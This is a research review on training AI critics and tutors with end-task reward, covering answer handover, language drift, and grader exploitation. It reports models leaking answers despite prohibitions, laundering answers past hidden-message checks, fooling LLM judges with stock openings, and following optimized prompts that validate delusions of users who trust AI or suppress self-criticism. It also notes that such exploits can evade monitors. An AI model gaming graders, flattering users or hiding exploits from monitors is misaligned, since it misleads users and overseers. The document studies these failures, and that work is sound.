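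Rewarding the critic only for the correctness of the final program gave it a strong reason to say "leave it". With the untrained critic, the reviser broke about 23% of the correct programs and repaired only 2.5% of the wrong ones. If asking for a revision had those effects, the critic should approve any program with more than about a 10% chance of being correct. The true threshold probably differs, because some of the untrained critiques were approvals. Still, the reviser was much more likely to break a correct program than to repair a wrong one, and the hints that Xie and colleagues used had already helped the critic tell the two apart.

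### The need for known answers

A verdict reward requires knowing whether the first answer was right. This takes little extra work when an answer key or tests already score the revision. But the first answers should come from a model that the verdict reward cannot influence. When Yang and colleagues trained a single model only on its critiques while it kept producing new answers to criticize, it appeared to learn to write wrong answers and then label them all wrong. Using a fixed set of answers worked much better.

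News summaries have no answer key, so Xi and colleagues used a reward model to score them. They trained the critic to predict the reward model's score for the first summary, and then to improve the revision's score. The critic's average prediction error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98, and the revised summaries scored 20.81, compared with 19.94 when the untrained model was the critic. But they used the same reward model for training and testing, so these gains don't show that the critic got better at judging summaries as a human reader would.

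## Do critics learn to hand over the answer?

A reward for correct verdicts doesn't stop a critic from rejecting a wrong answer and then stating the right one. This is answer handover, feedback that supplies the solution or all but a trivial part of it. The best measurements of whether end-task reward encourages it come from AI tutors rather than critics. In one experiment, a tutor gave away the solution in 29% of its dialogs before training and in 90% after training that rewarded only its student's success.

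### When handover pays

A critic can earn reward by handing over the answer only if it knows the answer, either because it can solve the problem or because it sees a reference solution. The reviser also has to read the critique before writing the answer that is scored. This second condition holds in most setups, including those of Xie and colleagues and Xi and colleagues.

The information given to the critic varies more. During reinforcement learning, CTRL's critic sees neither the unit tests nor a reference solution. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains critics for agents, the critic sees the official scoring of the agent's attempt, but its instructions limit it to one or two high-level suggestions. *SocraticPO* (2026) examines whether a teacher model should see the correct answer. A teacher that sees it may leak hints specific to the solution even when its prompt forbids this,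 and may work backward from the answer instead of diagnosing the student's reasoning. But a result on chemistry questions suggests that seeing the answer can improve the guidance considerably if the teacher uses it to find the student's error.

Xie and colleagues told their critic in its prompt, "Do NOT provide direct solutions." But CTRL's reward has no term for this rule, so a critique that breaks it gets the same reward as one that follows it, provided the program passes. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because its coefficient is only 0.001.

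One of CTRL's published critiques comes close to handing over the answer. The problem states whether each pair of neighbors in a circle of unknown numbers is equal, and the program must decide whether any set of numbers fits. The critic recommended union-find, a standard way of tracking which items belong to the same group. It told the reviser to group the positions that must be equal, then check that no two neighbors marked unequal share a group. That is the complete method, so the reviser only has to write the code. This is easy for a strong programmer but may not be for a weak model, so whether the critique hands over the answer depends on the reviser.

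Xie and colleagues did not measure how often their critic gave away the answer, so their results don't show whether training made this more common. Cupiał and colleagues found low leak rates, but in critics without such training.

### A tutor trained on its student's success

*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trains a tutor model with a setup that later work calls TutorRL. The tutor is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the student is a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They discuss a math problem for up to 16 turns. The student then writes eight solutions to the same problem with the dialog still in its context, and the tutor's reward is the share of solutions that are correct. Training uses GRPO, which compares eight dialogs about each problem.

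This resembles the critic's loop, with a student in place of the reviser. But the tutor has several turns, and in about half of the dialogs it starts before the student has attempted anything. A tutor should also withhold the answer so that the student learns to solve such problems alone, while a critic may have no reason to withhold it.

Handover also had a better chance in this experiment than in CTRL, because the untrained tutor could solve 66% of the problems and the student 25%, whereas CTRL's critic and reviser started as the same model. In the earlier counting example, handover beat an accurate diagnosis once the critic could solve about 46% of problems.

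Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues told the tutor never to reveal the answer, and also added a penalty:

reward = share of correct solutions − λ × (1 if a judge rejects the dialog, otherwise 0)

The judge model rejects dialogs in which the tutor leaks the solution or teaches poorly, for example by writing very long messages. The penalty for a rejected dialog, λ, has to be larger than what the tutor gains by stating the answer instead of giving a hint. Suppose the student succeeds 97% of the time when the tutor states the answer and 45% of the time after a good hint. With λ = 0.5, stating the answer earns 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47, which is still more than the 0.45 for a hint. With λ = 0.75, it earns only 0.22. But if the judge misses a third of the leaks, the average penalty drops to 0.5, and stating the answer again earns more than giving a hint.

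The table shows the results on 500 test problems. A judge from a different model family counted the leaks.

| Tutor | Gain in student's solve rate (points) | Dialogs with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Training only on the student's success tripled the leak rate, even though the prompt still forbade leaks. This is strong evidence that end-task reward can lead a model to hand over answers. A KL penalty with the same coefficient as in CTRL (0.001) did not prevent the increase.

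With λ = 0.5, the tutor leaked slightly less often than before training and kept 85% of the gain. Larger penalties mostly reduced both leaks and gains, but the tutor leaked more at λ = 1.0 than at 0.75, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

Tutors with a low penalty also found less obvious shortcuts, such as reducing the remaining work to a question like "2+3=?" Even a dialog that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present as good teaching is doubtful. In the problem, someone means to square a number but presses the square root key and gets 9. The tutor, trained with λ = 0.75, told the student that the correct answer would have been 81, then added that it was not giving the answer away. But 81 is the number the person entered, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561.

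### Hiding the tutor's words

TutorRL's penalty needs careful tuning because telling the answer raises the other part of the reward. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, tried to remove that advantage by changing the test. Their method, Eduardo, uses the same student model and goes like this:

1. The tutor and student discuss a problem, such as finding the sum of the prime factors of 85,085.
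2. The software replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" but keeps the student's.
3. The student tries a variant 16 times, here the sum of the prime factors of 34,034.
4. The reward compares the student's success rate with its rate on the same variant before any tutoring.

When the student improves, the gain is

gain = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

Before tutoring, the student solved this variant in 3 of 16 attempts. If it solved 8 of 16 afterward, the gain would be (0.5 − 0.1875) ÷ 0.8125, or about 0.38. Training reduces this reward somewhat if the tutor's messages or private reasoning are too long.

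Macina and colleagues also use a judge model to check whether everything the tutor states is correct and whether the tutor has avoided handing over the solution. If the tutor fails either check, its reward is −0.2 no matter how much the student gained.

A tutor fails the handover gate if it states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. It also fails if it gives away the key step in a question, such as "what do you get when you factor out x?"

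Macina and colleagues trained tutors with 4 billion parameters, leaving out one part at a time to find out what each contributes, and tested each tutor on 494 new problems. In the last column, a separate scoring model compares the tutor's messages with those of human teachers at the same point in real dialogs.

| Version | Gain on the variant | Dialogs with handover | Preferred to the human teacher |
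|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Same problem instead of a variant | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% figure is unreliable because 27% of that tutor's turns reached the student with no text, and a blank turn can't leak anything. Those turns were blank because the tutor's private reasoning had used up the space.

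Without the gates, the tutor handed over the solution about twice as often, but the student's gain hardly changed. The 95% confidence intervals for all four gains overlap almost completely. A tutor that gives away the solution therefore scores about as well on this measure as one that teaches.

Telling the student the solution still works when the student can no longer see what the tutor wrote, because the student may repeat the tutor's method in its own messages, which stay visible. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which they call "answer-echo laundering". The student's own attempts also account for much of the gain. An untrained Qwen2.5 tutor that handed over the solution in 93% of dialogs still produced a gain of 0.14.

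Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned." Their training algorithm is a variant of GRPO, so if telling the answer and teaching score equally well on average, training doesn't favor either, and a model that starts out telling can keep doing it. The hidden messages and the variant problem removed most of the benefit of telling, but only the gates penalized it.

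This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. The untrained model left 70% of its turns blank, so its 17% leak rate is not a meaningful baseline. The 61% could reflect a tendency the model already had or one that grew during training. Macina and colleagues also trained each version only once.

The choice of test problem also seems to matter. With both gates in place, testing on the same problem raised handover from 31% to 47%. A likely reason is that a gate removes the reward only for leaks that the training judge detects. A leak it misses earns more reward if the student can reuse the answer itself.

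Results also varied with the model. The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, handed over the solution in 9% of dialogs both before and after training. For a tutor with 14 billion parameters, the rate fell from 98% to 32%. The TutorRL tutor handed it over in 83% of dialogs, far more than any version with a penalty did in TutorRL's own evaluation. The judge here was different and probably applied a stricter standard, so leak rates from different papers are hard to compare.

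### A useful habit that training removed

Macina and colleagues also classified the 27-billion-parameter tutor's messages before and after training. The share that supplied answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, and the share that asked the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8%. But the tutor completely stopped asking the student to work independently. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help so that students learn to manage alone. This helps students over several problems, and each training dialog covered only one.

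This habit disappeared even though neither gate penalized it, probably because it used turns in which the tutor could have done something that raised the reward. By comparison, encouraging remarks neither helped nor hurt, and their share barely changed, from 1.7% to 2.0%.

Critics trained on a single revision have the same problem. Advice such as "always test your code on an empty list" might prevent many later mistakes, but the critic is rewarded for it only if it also improves the current answer.

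A hidden-message test could also work for critics. After the reviser has corrected its answer, researchers could delete the critique, keep the revision, and give the reviser a variant of the problem. If the reviser solved the variant, that would show it had written down something reusable, but not that the critic's diagnosis was true. A critic could still pass by dictating a complete method for the reviser to copy into its revision.

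### Penalizing leaks directly

In *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) train a model to rewrite questions so that frozen models solve them more often. The rewriting model can easily earn reward by putting the answer in the question, so they detect leaks by measuring how much more predictable the answer becomes.

A separate model estimates how predictable the correct answer is from the original question and from the rewritten one. The measure is perplexity, which for a one-token answer is 1 divided by the probability the model gives that answer. Lower perplexity means the answer is more predictable.

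leak ratio = perplexity given the original question ÷ perplexity given the rewritten question

If the ratio is above 5, the rewriter loses 1 point, which cancels the point for a correct answer. In one example, the question asks how many real roots an equation has, and the answer is 7. The perplexity is 35.81 at first, a probability of about 3%. If the rewritten question includes "It can be shown that the answer is seven", the perplexity falls to 1.10, or about 91%. The ratio is 32.6, so the penalty applies. It also applies if the number is disguised, since "The answer equals 2³ − 1" gives a ratio of 17.5.

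An answer that was obvious from the start doesn't trigger the penalty. Rewriting "What is 1+1?" as "Compute the sum of 1 and 1" gives a ratio of only 1.17. In a test with planted leaks, a threshold of 5 caught about 87% of them, and a threshold of 10 caught about half.

However, the measure can miss cases where the answer is given away. Perplexity can't go below 1, so the ratio can never exceed the original perplexity. If the model gives each of four options in a multiple-choice question a 25% chance, the original perplexity is 4. The ratio would then stay below 5 even if the rewriter stated the correct option outright.

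The penalty could also fall on good critiques, because an accurate diagnosis makes the right answer easier to predict. In the counting example, suppose the model gives 47 a 4% chance after seeing the problem and the wrong answer, and a 25% chance after also reading "You counted the multiples of 15 twice." The ratio is 25 ÷ 4 = 6.25, so the critic would be penalized for a true and useful critique. It would not be penalized for a false diagnosis that left the chance at 4%. Developers would have to set the threshold using real critiques, including very specific ones.

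Without the penalty, final accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.2 points lower across three models and two benchmarks. For example, the smallest model scored 59.42% instead of 61.57% on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school math problems. These losses are much smaller than the "catastrophic failure" that Zhou and colleagues warn leaks can cause when the rewriter works with new models. Validation accuracy without the penalty rose quickly at first and declined later in training, possibly because the rewriter leaked wrong answers on problems it couldn't solve.

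*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) checks for leaks in the message instead of the answer. A teacher model sees a question and its solution and writes an explanation for a student model. The teacher's reward depends partly on how probable the explanation makes the correct solution for the student. An explanation can do this without giving the student any reasoning to learn from, so the reward also favors explanations that the student would find likely from the question alone. Training compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each word, and words that are likely only if one already knows the solution lower the reward. The calculation includes the largest difference as well as the average, so one leaked number still lowers the reward in a long explanation.

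A penalty on surprising words could also discourage the most valuable critiques, which point out something the reviser would not have thought of.

A simpler approach is to filter the feedback. *Be My Tutor* (Byeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) has two models give each other feedback, tells them not to reveal final answers, and removes any direct reveals before the other model reads the feedback. Training a critic with such a filter would stop it from earning reward by stating the answer outright. But a filter that removes only the final answer would still let through a complete set of steps toward it.

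### When handover is harmless

Handover might not seem to be a problem if only the final answer matters. Someone with good tests for a program doesn't need to care whether the critic or the reviser found the fix. Forbidding critics from giving solutions can also make their feedback less useful. In the planted-fault experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, Qwen3-8B repaired more faults after feedback on how to fix them than after feedback on what was wrong. Human code reviewers often suggest the exact change for the same reason.

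If the critic is solving the problem itself, the fair comparison is with using the critic's own answer. In TutorRL, the student solved roughly 60% of problems after a dialog with a tutor trained without a penalty. The untrained tutor could solve 66% alone, so using its answers directly would have been more accurate.

A critic that hands over answers is also limited to problems it can solve. Critics are most useful when they can find mistakes in work they could not have produced, as when CTRL's critic helped GPT-4o on hard programming problems. That advantage shrinks if training teaches the critic to give answers instead of finding mistakes. The reviser may also copy a wrong answer, and nobody would notice without tests or an answer key.

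Handing over the answer defeats the purpose of feedback that is meant to teach, because a student who copies an answer may do no better on the next problem. It also makes the reviser's score a poor measure of how well the critic finds faults, since a critic can state the right answer without knowing where the first attempt went wrong.

A person who uses the critique to check an AI's work has a similar problem. If the critic offers only a different answer, the person has two answers and still has to work out which is right. For checking work, an accurate description of the fault matters more than whether the critique also includes a solution (see "Can critics trained this way help people check AI work?").

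## Do critiques turn into messages that work on only one reviser?

A critic could also learn wording that works on the reviser for reasons a person would not recognize. Language drift occurs when a trained model's messages move away from ordinary language, or from the ordinary meanings of words, while its reward rises. End-task reward permits this because it depends only on the revision. In the word-sorting example, nonsense that reliably made the reviser add "mug" would earn as much reward as "The word mug is missing."

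The trained critics described so far still write readable English, and their advice often helps other revisers. But no published study appears to measure language drift in a critic trained on end-task reward, so the evidence on drift comes from one informal check and from related systems.

### An informal check

Akyürek and colleagues read critiques from RL4F and found "minimal sign of semantic drift" in their fluency and naturalness. They report that close to 100% of the critiques for word sorting and everyday plans were grammatical, but that critiques of summaries were often repetitive or generic, such as "The answer is wrong, it is wrong and should be fixed." They don't give a sample size or a comparable figure for the critic before reinforcement learning.

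The sorting critic can also pass a grammar test easily, because its supervised training used a few set sentences, such as "The word house is repeated". It could stay grammatical by filling in the blank, even with the wrong word. The test can also miss critiques that make no literal sense. One critique of a plan for picking up a kettle read, "Plan tells you to reach for the kettle before you reach for it," but GPT-3 responded by deleting a redundant step.

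Akyürek and colleagues guess that drift stayed small because GPT-3 responds better to natural language than to gibberish. They say they used no explicit restraint against drift, and suggest that future work measure it. But their training did include a small KL penalty, with a starting coefficient of 0.01 for plans and summaries and 0.00001 for sorting.

### Drift in translation and in prompts

Researchers had already seen drift in other models trained on task success. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) used translation because it makes drift easy to measure. One model translated French photo captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. After both had learned to translate, further training rewarded the first model when its English raised the probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption. The second model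 learned from the correct captions. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100.

| Further training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German translator only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, task reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, plus rewards for fluency and for matching the photo | 23.65 | 27.87 |

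With task reward alone, the English score fell by more than half while the German score rose by 8.2 points. Training only the German translator raised the German score by 6.1 points, so most of the improvement didn't require drift.

Some words changed meaning. One pair of models used "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference English had "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words. Rewarding fluent English reduced such swaps but did not eliminate them. Lee and colleagues saw none once the reward also favored English that matched the photo.

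However, the German translator was learning too, so it could learn that "punk" meant a child. A frozen reviser can't learn a new code, so the critic can only use reactions the reviser already has.

Messages can still be unreadable when the model reading them is frozen. In RLPrompt, which used a frozen reader, one learned prompt for changing the sentiment of a review was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When Deng and colleagues allowed only fluent prompts, the prompts' perplexity under GPT-2 fell from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving the review's content also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4. Restricting the language therefore lowered performance here, although it raised performance in the translation experiment.

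Gibberish of this kind is at least easy to spot. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that such prompts consist mainly of punctuation and rarer nouns, and that a model's internal activity clearly distinguishes them from ordinary text. A fluent critique with an unusual effect would be harder to notice.

### Drift in models' own reasoning

The closest recent measurement concerns the reasoning that models write before they answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as

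language drift = average over prompts of KL(human language, model)

They prove that supervised training sets an upper limit on this quantity but reinforcement learning on correct answers alone does not, because it lets the reasoning take any form as long as the answers don't get worse. The proof doesn't show that this usually happens.

They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so it rises even if a model only becomes more confident in the right answers. A critic outputs only the message, and the most effective message may be ordinary English, so the theorem doesn't show that useful critics have to become unreadable.

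Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, using both supervised training and reinforcement learning. Three other models then read growing portions of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed what answer it would lead to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. For Qwen, there was almost no difference.

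Sullivan and Koller propose that models drift when they learn new abilities. Qwen already produced the right answer to about 61% of the problems before reinforcement learning and 79% after, while Llama went from about 8% to 23%. With only three models, other differences between them could also explain the result. Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning than models from separate supervised runs, which suggests that each reinforcement learning run drifted in its own direction. A critic that already writes sensible critiques before training may be closer to Qwen's case, but this is untested.

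### Tailored advice and exploitation

The critics trained by Kim and colleagues helped most when matched to their revisers. This could be the result of tailoring, where a critic gives true advice that its own reviser can carry out, or of exploitation, where it uses wording that would have the same effect whether or not it was true.

Polezhaev and colleagues describe what looks like tailoring. On web-search questions, their small agent tended to stop before it had enough evidence, and benefited most from advice to search for something specific. A larger agent tended to keep searching after finding the answer, and benefited most from advice to answer. The agents chose when to ask for advice, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the advice, but sound advice for one agent could distract the other.

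Tailoring a message to one model can be hard to distinguish from exploiting that model. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to advise a frozen GPT-4o mini. In one task, the advisor had to learn, from reward alone, how long each user wanted a review to be. Its advice at first contained made-up preferences, but moved toward the real ones during training. So task reward can make messages more accurate when the truth is useful to the model reading them.

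The same advisor worked less well with GPT-5. Asawa and colleagues attribute this to its advice being "especially tailored" to GPT-4o mini. Suppose GPT-4o mini writes 20% fewer words than requested. For a user who wants 500 words, the advisor would earn the highest reward by asking for 625. A model that follows instructions exactly would then write too much, and a person reading the advice would misunderstand what the user wants.

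*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) uses the term "pragmatic drift" for a gap between how the trained listener and a human interpret a message. Even when the speaker was guaranteed to know the language perfectly, the trained listener identified what the message referred to 96% of the time, while human listeners did so 88% of the time.

### Tests that separate them

Researchers could give the critique to a different reviser, paraphrase it, or ask people whether the fault it describes exists. The table shows the expected result of each test for different kinds of critique.

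| Critique | Different reviser | Paraphrase | Does the fault exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and widely useful | still works | still works | yes |
| True and tailored to one reviser | may fail | still works | yes |
| Special wording that affects one reviser | fails | fails | often no |
| Special wording that affects many revisers | still works | fails | often no |
| False diagnosis that prompts a full rewrite | still works | still works | no |
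| True diagnosis plus special wording | may work less well | may work less well | yes |

**A different reviser.** Polezhaev and colleagues trained their critics only with Qwen3-4B. The next table, calculated from their results, shows how many percentage points this training added to agents' success on MuSiQue.

| Agent | Passages supplied | Wikipedia search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.6 | 5.1 |
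| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.6 | 6.5 |

When passages were supplied, training the critic helped its own agent, Qwen3-4B, most, but it also helped Kimi K3, from a different developer, by 16.6 points. Much of what the critic learned therefore can't be a code that only Qwen3-4B responds to. Its training included no supervised stage, and the stated objective has no KL penalty, so neither was necessary for the advice to transfer. CTRL's critic also helped GPT-4o, though not on every benchmark.

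Transfer doesn't show that advice is true, however. An advisor that Asawa and colleagues trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the average number of steps Gemini 3 Pro took on programming tasks from 31.7 to 26.3. They conclude that the advice is "interpretable and insightful", but RLPrompt's gibberish transferred too, especially from smaller models to larger ones. It also transferred between models that fill in blanks and models that write from left to right, so testing critiques on a very different reviser may not reveal that they depend on special wording. In image classification, by contrast, *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that unreadable prompts behaved like codes for a single model and fluent prompts transferred better.

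Failure to transfer to other revisers doesn't prove exploitation either. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) applied prompts optimized for one model to others and found that the benefit depended on which two models were paired. Critiques whose advice was tailored to one reviser would also help some revisers more than others.

A **paraphrase test** changes a critique's wording and keeps its content. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) provides a suitable design from machine translation. A model rewrites feedback in a different tone or format, with instructions to keep the score, names, main issue and recommendation. Further runs use a second rewriting model and a nearly identical rewrite, which helps show the effect of the rewriting step itself.

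If a reviser repairs 60% of wrong answers after the original critiques and 58% after paraphrases, the exact wording matters little. If the rate falls to what the reviser achieves without a critique, the wording was probably responsible for the extra repairs. But a paraphrase can also lose a necessary technical term or make a garbled critique clear. And because a paraphrase keeps the content, this test can't detect whether a critique misdiagnoses the error or gives away the answer.

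The reverse test keeps the wording and changes the content, for example by replacing "mug" with "greek" in "The word mug is missing." If the revisions are just as good, the reviser wasn't using that content. *Feedback That Backfires* ran a similar test by leaving a failed call in the transcript but replacing the error with a neutral message.

Asking people whether the stated fault exists is the only one of these tests that directly checks whether the critique is true. They should see the problem and the first answer but not the revision, since a successful revision can make a false explanation look right. People may still read a sensible meaning into a garbled critique, as with the kettle, and on hard problems they may be unable to tell whether the fault exists. Even when they correctly confirm the fault, some other phrase in the critique may have produced the improvement.

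### What a KL penalty prevents

A KL penalty makes gibberish expensive because the starting critic would almost never write it. By the formula for the best critic under a penalty, a nonsense message becomes as common as a fluent critique when

extra success rate = β × ln(how many times less probable it was at the start)

For a message a billion times less probable, the logarithm is about 20.7. With β = 0.1, the message would need an advantage of more than 200 percentage points, which is impossible. With β = 0.001, the coefficient in CTRL, it would need only about two points. These figures are rough because GRPO rescales rewards. The critic would also have to sample the message, which is unlikely at such a low probability unless smaller steps toward it also earn reward.

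The KL penalty is much smaller for changes in fluent wording. Suppose the starting critic mentions boundary cases in 10% of its critiques and the trained critic does so in 90%. If nothing else changes, KL is about 1.76. With β = 0.001, the penalty is about 0.0018, which is less than the reward from a 0.2-percentage-point rise in the average success rate. Even a tiny benefit from mentioning boundary cases would therefore outweigh the penalty, whether or not the answers have any.

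The KL penalty gives some protection against changes in meaning, because the reference model also reads the problem and the first answer. A translator that has just read the French word for "child" would rarely write "punk", so a strong enough penalty would discourage that swap. By contrast, the language model used for the fluency reward in the translation experiment never saw the French. But the penalty does little against false claims that the starting critic already makes often.

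Fluency may not make messages easier to interpret. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a language model. Adding a fluency penalty to a standard search method did not significantly change how interpretable people found the prompts.

Developers could also reduce the reward for special wording by paraphrasing each critique before the reviser reads it, or by training the critic with several revisers. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) offers some support for the second method. Training its critics on attempts by more than one coding agent produced more balanced gains across agents, though those critics learned from examples. Neither method would remove the reward for a fluent, false diagnosis that makes every reviser start over.

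## If the grader can be gamed, will the critic help game it?

A critique that is readable and works on many revisers can still raise the score by leading the reviser to exploit a flaw in the tests or in a judge model. No published study appears to measure how often critics trained on end-task reward do this, so the evidence comes from related systems.

### A special case that beats a repair

Suppose a program has to check whether the brackets in a text are properly nested. The first version accepts any text with as many "(" as ")" and as many "[" as "]". The grader has three tests: `([])` is properly nested, while `(()` and `([)]` are not. This version fails the third test, because the counts match but the order is wrong.

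The critic writes two critiques, and a rather weak reviser follows each. The rates are invented.

| Critique | Passes the three tests | Correct program | Passes with `[(])` as a fourth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The code ignores order. Each closing bracket must match the latest one still open." | 80% | 75% | 76% |
| "Reject any text that contains `[)`." | 98% | 0% | 0% |

If the two critiques are equally common in a large GRPO group, the special-case critique gets an average advantage of +0.29 and the true diagnosis gets −0.29. If training continues until the critic writes only the special-case critique, the pass rate rises from 89% to 98%, while the share of correct programs falls from 37.5% to zero.

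Adding the fourth test reverses this, and the true diagnosis gets +0.78. But the critic could then recommend rejecting `(]` as well. The revision would pass all four tests and still wrongly accept `([())]`. Checking the program on many random texts would greatly reduce the reward for this kind of patching.

A real critic would rarely learn a trick that works on only one problem. CTRL's critic, for instance, never sees the tests and goes through its training problems only twice. It could more easily learn a habit that works on many problems, such as recommending separate code for the examples in the problem statement. Its slower revisions may reflect a mild habit of this kind.

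Coding agents often find ways to game a grader without a critic's help. In an earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues studied agents that repeatedly revised code to improve a proxy measure of performance. On KernelBench, which involves code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimizations improved the proxy without improving performance on the real task. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%.

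### Telling the reviser what a judge likes

A critic could exploit some judge models with a single line of advice. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge rewarded a model based on how its answers compared with a reference solution. Training collapsed, and the model ended up writing little more than openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge consistently accepted. With this judge, a critic would be rewarded for advising "Just write 'Solution'", though anyone who read the revisions would notice.

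Unsupported claims of success are harder to notice. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examines responses that earned high scores partly by claiming to be correct. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42 when a model regraded them with instructions not to reward such claims alone, though part of the drop may be because the second grading was stricter in general. A critic could encourage the same behavior by advising the reviser to end with a statement that it has met every requirement.

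*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a setup closer to a critic and reviser. One model rewrote another's instructions to raise a judge's score, mostly for reviewing contracts and other legal documents. After one rewrite adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*).

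In Wahi's later design, one model diagnoses failures but may not propose new instructions, and another writes the changes. This is meant to stop a model from inventing an explanation to justify the edit it prefers. A critic trained on end-task reward lacks this safeguard because it writes both the diagnosis and the advice. The evidence is one engineer's field report, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

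### Instructions written for flawed rewards

Biddulph and Carroll studied the problem more systematically on three types of task with known flaws in the reward. They used a method called GEPA, in which a strong model is given the current system prompt and ten of the other model's responses with their rewards, then writes a new prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt as a candidate if it raises the average reward on the same ten tasks. The model that followed the prompts was always Qwen3-30B-A3B.

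The first task was the multiple-choice questions with misleading hints. In the second, users asked about delusional ideas, and notes from earlier conversations showed whether each user trusted AI. The third was to write a chain of words in which each neighboring pair appears in a common phrase, and then criticize the chain. The grader also read the criticism, so honest doubts could lower the score.

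A monitor model checked whether each prompt stated the exploit. The last column gives the exploitation rate under the highest-scoring prompts, counting only cases where exploitation was possible.

| Task | Exploit | Prompts that stated it | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | follow the hint | 603 of 632 | 94–100% |
| Delusional ideas | agree with users who trust AI | 36 of 86 | 92% |
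| Word chains | avoid real self-criticism | 31 of 99 | 92% |

Many of the prompts counted rarely led to exploitation, so there was little for them to state. By contrast, the best prompt for word chains included the instruction "Never say 'Invalid' or express doubt about your own answer." The best prompt for delusional ideas instructed the model to sort users by how much they trusted AI, then validate the trusting users' ideas and debunk the skeptics' ideas.

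Most runs included an instruction to look for exploits. Leaving it out made almost no difference on the multiple-choice questions. On word chains, only one run without the instruction led to frequent exploitation. In that run, the monitor found the exploit in the prompts that produced 32% of the exploiting responses, compared with 93% in similar runs with the instruction.

Biddulph and Carroll also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B-A3B itself on the same rewards. On word chains, the trained model's written reasoning revealed the exploit in only about 1% of comparable cases. The prompts were therefore easier to monitor than the trained model's reasoning, even without the instruction to look for exploits. For word chains, this comparison rests on a single run.

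Removing the exploit from a prompt worked best when the editing model was given a description of it. On word chains, this reduced the average exploitation rate from 47% to 25%, while a general definition of reward hacking reduced it only to 43%. The editing model did not recognize "Do NOT include critique" as an exploit when it wasn't shown that users had asked for criticism. A monitor for critiques would likewise need access to the problem and information about what the grader rewards.

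### What carries over to a critic

A reviser that would not exploit the grader on its own will do so only if something in the critique leads it to. A reader may be able to spot it, as with these prompts.

But a system prompt has to work for every question, so it usually has to state a general rule, while a critique deals with one answer and can apply a rule without stating it. One multiple-choice question asked who Zeus's father was. The right answer was Cronus, but a fake piece of grading code pointed to Apollo. A prompt has to tell the model to follow such code. A critic could read the code and write, "You have confused two myths. The father is Apollo." A reader who knows the myths would see that this is false, but would not learn that the critic was following grading code. The general rule would be stored in the critic's parameters, where nobody can read it directly.

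There is also far more text to check. A person can read one system prompt in full, but CTRL's training produced about 1.2 million critiques, so people would have to sample them or use another model as a monitor.

Some exploits need no explicit instruction. In one case, telling the model to use words such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" led it to support delusional beliefs with pseudoscience. Most of these indirect prompts remained after the editing model removed the main description of the exploit, and Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would probably notice them. However, reinforcement learning might favor indirect advice if a monitor penalizes only explicit advice.

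A critic can also benefit from an exploit by saying nothing about it. In an early version of the word-chain task, Qwen3-30B-A3B rarely criticized its own chains whatever the prompt said, so no prompt needed to tell it not to. If a reviser already writes special cases to pass tests, a critic could earn reward by never objecting, and nothing in its critiques would reveal the problem.

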